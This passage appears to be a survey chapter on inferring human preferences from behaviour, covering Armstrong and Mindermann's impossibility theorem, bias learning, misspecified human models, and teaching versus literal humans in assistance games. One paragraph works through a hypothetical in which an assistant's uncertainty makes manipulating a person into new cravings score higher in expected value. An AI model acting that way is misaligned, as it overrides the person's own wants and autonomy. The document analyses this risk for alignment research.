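Every human model described so far requires the designer to specify something, such as β, a search budget, a forgetting rate or a mistaken belief about which switch does what. The assistant can't see any of these. It sees only the person's actions, which depend both on what she wants and on how she tries to get it. If she keeps pressing the switch for the hob, she may want the hob, or she may want the oven and have the switches confused. Watching her for longer may not show the assistant which is true.

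Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching a person's behaviour is not enough to identify both her values and her errors. They describe her by a reward function R, which contains everything she wants, and a planner p, which contains all her skills, habits and biases. The planner turns the reward function into a policy π = p(R), which is her behaviour. They assume the assistant knows the environment perfectly and knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching and only has to split π back into p and R.

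### Tea or coffee

Suppose a woman can make tea or coffee every morning, and always makes tea. Let R have only two possible values, "prefers tea" and "prefers coffee". A planner assigns a drink to each value, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | Makes, if she prefers tea | Makes, if she prefers coffee | Preferences that fit her behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
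| Anti-rational | Coffee | Tea | Coffee |
| Always tea | Tea | Tea | Either |
| Always coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Neither |

Of the eight combinations of planner and preference, four predict tea, and in two of those four she prefers coffee. If the assistant initially treats all eight as equally likely, after her first cup of tea it still thinks she is equally likely to prefer coffee or tea. Seeing her drink tea on another thousand mornings won't change this, because the four remaining combinations all predict tea every time.

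The assistant does better if it assumes people are usually rational. With a prior of 70% on the rational planner and 10% on each of the others, the first cup raises the probability that she prefers tea to 80%. The probability then stays at 80% forever, and that number depends entirely on the prior.

Even when choices are noisy, the same behaviour can fit different combinations of values and errors. Suppose a person makes tea rather than coffee on 88% of mornings. If she is Boltzmann-rational, tea may be worth 2 more than coffee to her with β = 1, or 1 more with β = 2. Coffee may also be worth 1 more than tea with β = −2, which means she tends to choose the worse option.

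Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove it, they choose the planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. They also show that if a planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behaviour, then −p and −R fit it equally well. The planner −p treats each reward function the way p would treat its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R) in every environment. If the person's true reward function is R, an assistant that settled on −R would try to minimise R.

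The assistant can't avoid large losses by hedging, either. If each drink can be worth anything from −1 to 1, serving the wrong one can mean a loss of 2, and choosing by coin toss can still mean an expected loss of 1. In general, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities than the one between planner and reward, which remains however many environments the assistant sees. Doubling every reward changes neither what a rational person does nor what an assistant should do for her. Two reward functions may also lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, but an assistant can tell them apart by watching a rational person in enough environments.

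The same problem arises in less contrived cases. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models simulated drivers with limited attention on roads with cones, parked cars and ice. For comparison, it fits a standard inverse reinforcement learning model, which assumes unlimited attention. This model infers from the same driving that there is a bonus for visiting patches of ice, so a car that acted on it would seek out ice.

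### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

An anti-rational coffee lover is a contrived explanation, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Applying p to R gives the policy, and this takes only a few extra instructions. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
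2. A few instructions also turn the policy into a pair. One such pair is a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another is a planner that takes whatever pays most right now, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses both parts of the second.
3. These three pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits, though none of them says anything useful about what she wants.
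4. The pair that people would call correct is more complex, because it also has to record where she errs and by how much.

They illustrate the last step with anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers influence people's judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct pair has to include such details. It also has to reflect someone's view of what counts as an error, which can differ between cultures and even within one person over time.

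The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language. The fourth is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, and their argument for it has a gap. They show that the correct pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If the brain produces behaviour by planning from something like a set of wants, the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the correct pair. The three useless pairs would then need that program plus a few more instructions, so the correct pair would be simpler than they are.

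However, closing that gap would not rule out the opposite pair. Reversing both signs takes almost no extra code, and sometimes none, since one can describe the same behaviour as maximising a reward or minimising a cost. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs "normative assumptions" about her reward or her planner, which it could not learn from any observation of her behaviour. People must already use some assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about whether a friend has made a mistake, even though the theorem applies to them too.

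It is unclear how many assumptions an assistant would need. Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic case and a pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, designers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias" and "people are at least weakly rational", and the system learns enough from them about what a preference is to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too similar for a few labels to separate. Someone who pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number behaves much like someone who pays more for chocolate in a gold box, but most people would call only the first an error.

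### Teaching, answering and correcting

The original assistance game and the generalised update both avoid the theorem by fixing the planner in advance, which is a strong normative assumption. The theorem applies once the designer treats the planner as unknown and adds it to the hidden state alongside θ. The assistant can then rule out combinations of planner and θ that don't fit the human's behaviour, but it must rely on its prior to choose among the rest.

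In an assistance game the human can also teach, answer questions and correct mistakes, but these actions are part of her policy, so different combinations of values and errors can explain them too. For example, if the assistant asks whether she wants tea, a rational tea lover says yes, and so does an anti-rational coffee lover, who acts against her own preferences. Both would also send back coffee if the assistant brought it.

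Nobody expects to meet someone who loves coffee but always acts to avoid it, and questions are useful in practice because people mostly answer them honestly. Relying on their honesty is also a normative assumption, but a mild one. More ordinary errors, such as overlooking part of a task, also affect teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from unguided demonstrations, then directs the person's attention to features of the task that those demonstrations left unclear and collects more demonstrations. People attend to different things in the two rounds, so the method assumes their values stay the same but fits separate rationality parameters to each round. A robot that used the same parameters for both could mistake something the person overlooked for something they don't care about.

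Comparing what people do with what they approve of may help, as Sammy Martin suggests in a comment on Armstrong's post. Suppose someone eats a doughnut every day but rejects any plan in which the assistant buys her one. If she has the same values in both cases, the difference must come from her biases. The assistant still needs to know whether her actions or her approval are more biased, since she may be giving in to temptation at the shop or giving the respectable answer when asked.

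An assistant can also change the behaviour it learns from, and Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about the planner could lead it to do so. Suppose serving a person's existing wants is worth 10. The assistant could instead manipulate her into craving something easy to provide. If she now truly wants the new thing, the result is worth 100, and if she has merely lost control of her behaviour, it is worth 9.5 by her old values. Even if the assistant gives the first interpretation a probability of only 1%, manipulating her has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which is more than 10, so it manipulates her.

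### Tasks where the goal is known

One practical normative assumption is that the designer knows what people want in some tasks. The assistant can learn how people err in those tasks, then use that knowledge to interpret their behaviour in others. Two projects described earlier rely on this assumption. Reddy and colleagues inferred a player's mistaken physics from tasks with known rewards, and Laidlaw and colleagues recorded Minecraft players who were all working from a given blueprint. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also learns behaviour models from tasks with known rewards, and describes its setup as an assistance game with a learning phase and an acting phase.

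When the reward is known, behaviour can also reveal beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite research on professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game. This assumption, with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, was enough to recover what servers believed about how serve direction affects their chances.

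All of this depends on people making the same kinds of errors in the new task. People may make different errors when designing their own kitchen than when copying a blueprint, because they have no blueprint to check their work against and may not know what they want until they see it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a program can learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because an anti-rational person with the opposite reward is just as consistent. They therefore added one of two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm:

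- Algorithm 1 assumes that the rewards are known in some tasks. It trains a neural network to plan as the person does in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain her behaviour in the others.
- Algorithm 2 assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner in simulated tasks, then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they match her behaviour.

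The tests used random 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The twelve simulated people included an optimal one, two with present bias (one naive, one sophisticated), a short-sighted one, and two who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. Each algorithm received 8,000 policies, and Algorithm 1 was also given the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The score is the reward an optimal planner earns using the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible. The table shows the average published results for the people without noise, those with noise, and all twelve.

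| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Algorithm 2 (person close to optimal) | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without its optimal starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

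Both algorithms beat the fixed assumptions on average, but Algorithm 2 did only about as well as the better assumption in each column. Most of its advantage came from not having to decide in advance whether the person was noisy. Algorithm 1 learned more, especially about people who combined noise with present bias, for whom it scored about 99%, compared with about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption. Without its optimal starting point, Algorithm 2 learned almost nothing useful about the rewards, as expected from the theorem.

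The last row shows that, for people who acted without noise, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of them beat both learning algorithms. This was because the neural network the algorithms used was only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks would reduce this loss, but the algorithms would still need one of the two further assumptions.

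### Errors that reveal preferences

If the assistant has the right planner, a person's errors can be useful evidence about her values. In the simplest example in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), one action is worth θ, which may be 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so the assistant cannot learn θ from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the assistant can work out θ from her error rate if it sees enough choices.

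This works only if the assistant knows β, because her errors reveal only the product of β and θ.

Chan and colleagues then simulated people with many biases, each defined by a change to the Bellman equation. They used simulations because nobody can check an inference about a real person's reward function against the truth. In 20 random environments, the assistant had to identify one of 64 possible reward functions from up to 30 actions per trajectory, and it was given an exact model of the person's bias. With enough data, every bias except one based on prospect theory had at least one setting that made inference easier than with a rational person. The most informative simulated people were those who overestimated their chances of good outcomes by a certain amount.

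In a driving simulation, a driver wants to move into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and the assistant has to work out which of four weights she puts on speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges whatever the weight, and the assistant gives the true weight a typical probability of 25%, no better than guessing. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares a lot about speed, she leaves the road to overtake. The typical probability then rises to 50%.

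But these rational people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, a rational human would show how much she cares about speed if this helped the assistant enough to outweigh what she lost by doing so. The result therefore doesn't show that a person who errs is better for the team than one who teaches. Leaving the road also makes the driver herself worse off.

The benefit also disappears if the model is wrong. When the assistant treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for her to consider. An assistant using the Boltzmann model infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one.

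An assistant that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an assistant that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount on later rewards and a fixed planning horizon. A designer may therefore need only a rough idea of how people err, but has to get it from somewhere other than the behaviour the assistant interprets.

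### More environments and better questions

In recent work on identification, the question of when data determine a single answer, researchers mostly assume the planner is known and ask what else is needed. Rawat and Rust calculate that in an ordinary decision problem with ten states and two actions, ten numbers specify a person's policy, but it takes 211 to specify her rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, likewise note that more reward functions fit the observed behaviour when the discount factors are unknown.

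A good fit to behaviour is little evidence that the inferred rewards are right. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any policy that gives every action some probability looks Boltzmann-rational under some reward function, but that function may not be the person's own. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that a person takes it. These rewards predict her choices perfectly, but each one includes the value of whatever the action usually leads to. If she takes the lift to reach a café, the assistant learns that she likes the lift, and it still sends her up after the café moves downstairs.

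Observing her in a second environment can correct this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine the rewards up to a constant. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, even with unlimited, idealised feedback. For example, observing someone in a home without stairs can't show how much they mind climbing them. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds a similar limit for a leader learning a follower's reward. A single pair of policies may not determine the reward exactly, or even well enough to predict the follower's best responses, even though the method assumes that some of the players are approximately optimal.

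False beliefs are a more hopeful case, because asking the right questions can separate them from values. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who compares short clips of a robot looking for treasure in a grid, where every step has a reward of −1. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves to the left edge. A model that assumes her beliefs are correct infers that she likes the left edge for its own sake.

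Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by adding the rewards in it to V, her estimate of the value of the place where it ends. If each step has a reward of −1 and she values the left edge at 9 and another place at 6, a one-step clip to the edge scores 8 and a two-step clip to the other place scores 4. Her mistake about the grid affects only V. When two clips end in the same place, V cancels out, so her choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

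They prove that if rewards and values of this kind reproduce all her choices between clips, the rewards also rank complete futures as she would, even if her beliefs are false. The proof needs two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents her preferences over complete futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it, and that the long run she imagines doesn't depend on how the clip ended. The second axiom is a normative assumption, since it allows her to be wrong about the world but not about which imagined future she prefers. An assistant could ask for such choices during a game, and for the confused cook at the switches, the answers would help more than watching her cook for longer.

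### Looking inside

The theorem concerns behaviour, so evidence about how a person reaches her decisions could get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and infer from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Alice makes the same call and acts rationally in both cases, even though the two goals are exact opposites.

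If Alice were a computer program, one could find out what she wants by reading her code, provided that a variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. For a human player, someone would first have to find the corresponding quantities in her brain and establish what they represent.

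## What happens when the human model is wrong

No assistant will have a perfect human model, so it matters how much harm the model's errors do. A human model is robust to an error if the assistant still earns nearly as much reward, or still infers nearly the right θ. An assistant can meet the first criterion without meeting the second, because a wrong θ does no harm if it leads to the same actions as the right one.

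A designer can get the noise level wrong, for example by assuming β = 5 for someone whose β is 1. The designer may also leave out a bias, such as the cook's false belief about her two switches. Finally, the designer may assume that the human is teaching when she is acting as if alone, or the reverse.

### Four humans and four assistants

Malik and colleagues tested some of these errors in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes. Their simulated human either taught the assistant or acted literally, and either chose perfectly or made Boltzmann errors. They planned one assistant for each of these four humans, then paired every assistant with every human. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish.

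| Human | Assistant expects a teacher without errors | Expects a teacher with errors | Expects a literal human without errors | Expects a literal human with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.754 |
| Teaches, errors | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.752 |
| Literal, no errors | 0.743 | 0.686 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Literal, errors | 0.357 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 0.484 |

In this kitchen task, success depended far more on whether the human taught than on whether the assistant had the right model of her errors. With a teacher who made errors, an assistant that assumed she made none succeeded 96.1% of the time, and one that modeled her errors succeeded 96.9% of the time. With a literal human who made errors, no assistant reached 50%. Averaged over the four assistants, teaching raised the success rate with an error-prone human from 41% to 91%.

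The assistant built for a literal human who makes errors is the exception. It does best with that human but fails a quarter of the time with a perfect teacher, probably because it treats many of the teacher's signals as errors.

Differences of a few points in this table mean little. The assistant planned for a literal human who makes no errors scored 0.698 when paired with that human, while an assistant planned for a teacher scored 0.743 with the same human. A true best response would score at least as high as any other assistant, so the gap must come from sampling error or approximate planning.

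Surprisingly, an assistant that expects a literal human who makes no errors also gets a perfect score with a teacher. A fixed code, such as waiting as a way to ask for a sandwich, would probably confuse this assistant. The score makes more sense if the teacher adapts her signals to her assistant, but the paper doesn't say whether she does.

A follow-up used ten ways of choosing instead of two: perfect choice, Boltzmann choice with β = 1 or 5, and ε-greedy choice with ε = 0.1 or 0.01, each with and without a bias towards waiting. The biased humans received an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited, compared with 1 for the right dish. All ten types of human could again either teach or be literal. Teaching again made the pair much more successful and less sensitive to the human's errors.

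### Do people teach?

A designer can't choose how the human behaves, so the result is useful only if people teach the robot. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people played the cooking game on a computer. One robot was designed for a human who teaches, and the other for a literal human. Each person played eight games, one with each robot for two, three, four and five recipes. Each game lasted two rounds, and the robot moved first.

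Over all the games, the robot that expected teaching did only slightly better (p = 0.08, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the robots were equally good). It had a clear advantage only with five recipes, and each robot played 12 of those games. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would only watch, so the study is weak evidence that people teach without prompting. The labels may also have influenced the ratings. However, many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. The participants were aged 18 to 25, ten were men, and ten had a technical background. Two-round games also make teaching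 easy, since there is little to plan.

More informative data come from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, which Milli and Dragan reanalysed. Sixty people recruited online moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. In half of the conditions, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other half, they knew that a learner would watch their moves and then play a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus.

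People in the teaching condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which wastes time but shows the learner that the tiles are harmless. Even so, the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In the ordinary condition, the literal model described about 90% of people better. So people do teach when they have a reason to, but a substantial minority of them still seem to act literally.

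### Which interpretation is safer?

An assistant that can't tell whether someone is teaching could interpret a teacher literally and learn too little from her, or mistake a literal human for a teacher and infer too much from his behavior. Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where both players share a payoff, a teacher with an assistant that interprets her literally always earns at least as much as a literal human with an assistant that mistakes him for a teacher.

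Call the literal human H₀ and the assistant that best responds to her R₀. The teacher, H₁, is a human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. She need not be optimal. The pragmatic assistant, R₁, is the best response to H₁. If U is the payoff of a pair, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with her as R₀ does.
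2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so it does at least as well with her as R₁ does.

The block-building task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrates what the theorem does not settle. Suppose again that the first shape has a prior probability of 1/4 and needs a side move, while the second allows a side or a top move. If neither player makes errors, the literal assistant always builds the second shape. The pragmatic assistant takes a side move as a request for the first shape and a top move as a request for the second.

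| Human | Literal assistant builds the right shape | Pragmatic assistant builds the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Literal | 75% | 62.5% |

The theorem compares a teacher paired with a literal assistant (75%) to a literal human paired with a pragmatic assistant (62.5%). But these pairs have different humans, and the designer chooses only the assistant. Compared with the literal assistant, the pragmatic assistant gains 25 percentage points if the human teaches and loses 12.5 if she doesn't, so it is the better choice whenever the probability that she teaches is above one third. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that a designer should choose the literal assistant.

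Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer a different defence of pragmatic assistants. They argue that such an assistant responds more to what the human does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and so gives her more control. In the example, a literal human who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic assistant could learn to place her block on top next time. This helps people who use an assistant often enough to learn how it responds, but not on their first try.

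### A surprising result with real teachers

The best argument for literal interpretation comes from the human data. Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic assistant guess which of the eight reward functions each person had. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic assistant did worse with literal people than the literal assistant did with people who were trying to teach. But even with these teachers, the pragmatic assistant did slightly worse than the literal one. That difference could be chance, but the pragmatic assistant had been clearly ahead in simulations with model teachers.

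Part of the explanation may be that some of the supposed teachers were literal. When 30% of the simulated teachers behaved literally, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant was still more accurate, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A more realistic model, in which people choose half of their moves to teach and half literally, predicted the real teachers' moves far better than either pure model. But an assistant that used it guessed the teachers' rewards no more accurately.

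A model can even predict behaviour better and infer goals worse. Milli and Dragan give a small example, which can be told with the kitchen's ingredients. Suppose the data contain nine choices. When she wanted a sandwich, she chose meat twice and bread once. When she wanted soup, she chose bread twice and tomatoes four times. Two models agree about sandwiches but differ about soup:

| Model | Chance of bread if she wants soup | Chance of tomatoes if she wants soup | Chance of soup after she picks bread |
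|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model A matches her soup choices exactly and gives the nine choices four times the probability that model B does. Yet two of the three times she chose bread, she wanted soup, as an assistant using model B would infer. The inferences in the last column start from even odds between the dishes, but the data contain twice as many soups as sandwiches. Model B's error about bread happens to cancel the error in this prior. With the right prior, model A would give better inferences here. A designer who improves only one part of the model may therefore remove an error that was canceling another.

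### Errors that leave the answer intact

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors some common human models tolerate. Let f be the assumed human model and g the rule the person really follows. Both turn a reward function into a policy. If her true reward function is R\*, the assistant sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on a reward function R_h that explains it under the assumed model, so that f(R_h) = g(R\*). The model f is robust to g if:

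1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
4. f and g are different.

The first condition makes the inferred reward function acceptable despite the error. The second requires the model to give acceptable answers when it is correct, and the third ensures that the assistant never sees behaviour its model rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

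By this test, a model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error. If the model assumes that a person picks at random among her best actions, for example, the assistant concludes that whatever she does is optimal. She departs from this model only when she takes an action that isn't optimal, and the assistant then has the wrong optimal policy. The stricter standard is out of reach even when the model is right, except in trivial environments, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how she ranks the actions she never takes.

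A Boltzmann model is more robust because it still identifies the optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often. Suppose she values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0, and is ε-greedy with ε = 0.3. She then picks tea 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 correctly infers that she likes tea best, but it puts tea about 2.1 above coffee and infers that she likes coffee and water equally. If the tea runs out, the assistant has no reason to bring her coffee rather than water.

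A wrong β is the only error in a Boltzmann model that still lets the assistant infer the full ranking correctly. An assistant that assumes β = 5 for someone with β = 1 infers rewards that are a fifth of their true size, but in the right proportions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for a closely related noise model, provided the rescaled reward is among those the learner considers.

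That proviso matters in an assistance game, where Θ is often a short list. In the kitchen, every dish is worth 1, and Θ has no θ in which she wants soup only a fifth as much. The assistant can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards, so it becomes overconfident. Suppose she picks between two buttons, one for each dish, and the assistant starts with even odds on which dish she wants. If β is 1, her choice is right 73% of the time, but an assistant that assumes β = 5 is 99.3% sure of it. Suppose the assistant could also ask her and get a reliable answer, but asking reduced the reward by 0.1. It should ask, because asking is worth 0.9 and acting at once is worth only 0.73. The overconfident assistant acts at once because it expects 0.993 from doing so.

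### Errors that do not

Biases are harder to tolerate than noise. Skalse and Abate's *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) replaces equivalence with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and at most 1. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one. For the usual models, any error about the discount factor or how the world works, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one.

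A tiny error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person can take a loan that gives her 950 now and requires her to repay 1,000 in the next step. If her discount factor is 0.95, the loan is worth nothing to her, so she accepts or declines it at random. An assistant that assumes 0.96 would expect her to value the loan at −10. To explain her indifference, it must conclude that the repayment hurts her by only about 990. If the sums are 100 times larger, the error in that estimate is about 1,000, even though everything else she cares about may be worth 1 or less.

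This theorem covers every possible reward function, including those with huge positive and negative values that nearly cancel. An assistance game with a short list of plausible rewards may include none of these functions. But a designer who learns a flexible reward function from behaviour, for instance with a neural network, can't assume they are excluded.

According to the same theory, Boltzmann models are not robust to arbitrary small changes in behaviour. With β = 1, someone who values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0 picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite values picks it 49.75% of the time. Half a percentage point of error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on reward functions close to zero, which they consider unlikely. If the values really are 0.01 and 0, the mistake also does almost no harm.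 It is serious only if the person cares a lot about the choice but chooses very noisily, and that person's choices would look the same as those of someone who barely cares.

### How bad is a small error on average?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that when actions are continuous, a human policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead to a squared error in the inferred θ that is more than half the maximum possible.

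In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. If she picks 0.9, the assistant infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number almost exactly equal to 0.9. If the range of such numbers is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, yet it makes 0.9 strong evidence that θ is near 0. Hong and colleagues consider this example contrived because the quirk affects exactly the number that the person happened to pick.

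The good news needs an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of her behaviour from the model

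where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c = 1 and the average divergence is 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

The paper also bounds the divergence that particular biases can cause, but the bounds are loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound allows a divergence of up to 32 from a false belief that shifts the transition probabilities by a total of 0.01, so it rules out almost nothing.

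The experiments are more reassuring, because small differences between the assumed model and the simulated behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and Lunar Lander by simulating people who underestimated randomness, were short-sighted, misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. They then trained a policy to imitate ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and treated that policy as the true human behaviour. As they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of where the player wanted to land steadily improved. However, they moved the model directly towards the true behaviour, and a designer who fixes one bias at a time may not see such steady improvement.

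Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure of error, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders, and that log-concavity is hard to check. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where log-concavity fails. The two results are compatible, since Skalse and Abate cover the worst case over all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues cover an average case with a few parameters. An assistance game with a small, well-chosen Θ is closer to the average case.

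Large errors in the human model can do serious harm. When Chan and colleagues modeled many kinds of biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the biases affected it under a correct model.

Two results from 2026 weaken the assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows the expert to be slightly mistaken about her objective, as long as a single reward function close to her true one explains her behaviour in every environment. Acting on the inferred reward in new environments then works about as well as the expert does. This covers someone who consistently overvalues tea, but not the cook, whose false belief makes her seem to want different things in different rooms. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* infers rewards from someone whose behaviour changes as she learns, and assumes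 less about her than earlier work that required her to be noisily optimal or to learn greedily.

### Planning for several kinds of human

An assistant can also keep several human models and learn which one fits. The planner adds the model to the hidden state, next to θ, and updates its belief about both. In the block-building example, suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 that the human teaches. After a side move, the probability of the first shape is

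0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

where the second term in the denominator is the chance that she wants the second shape, is literal and happens to choose the side. A purely pragmatic assistant would be certain of the first shape, and a purely literal one would put it at 0.4. The mixed assistant builds the first shape but knows that it may be wrong, so it would ask first if asking were cheap. Over all games it succeeds 89% of the time, against 75% for the literal assistant.

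The 2018 update can handle such a mixture, because the human knows which type she is. The solver uses her Q-values if she teaches and fixed probabilities if she is literal. However, each added trait multiplies the number of human models. Five noise levels, two types (teaching or literal) and three possible biases make 30 models, so with four recipes each alpha-vector has 120 entries per world state instead of four. As with any hidden variable, the solver can also discard fewer plans when the vectors are longer.

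An assistant that works from a list of possible human models is protected only against the errors those models include. The real teachers in the grid experiment differed from both listed models, and using a mixture of the two didn't help. The assistant also still depends on its prior wherever two listed models predict the same behaviour.

A more cautious designer could look at the worst outcomes instead of assigning probabilities to the human models. The 2018 table provides an example. An assistant's shortfall is the gap between its result and the best result among the four assistants for the same human.

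| Assistant expects | Lowest success rate | Largest shortfall | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without errors | 0.357 | 0.127 | 0.765 |
| Teacher with errors | 0.409 | 0.075 | 0.766 |
| Literal human without errors | 0.378 | 0.106 | 0.762 |
| Literal human with errors | 0.484 | 0.246 | 0.664 |

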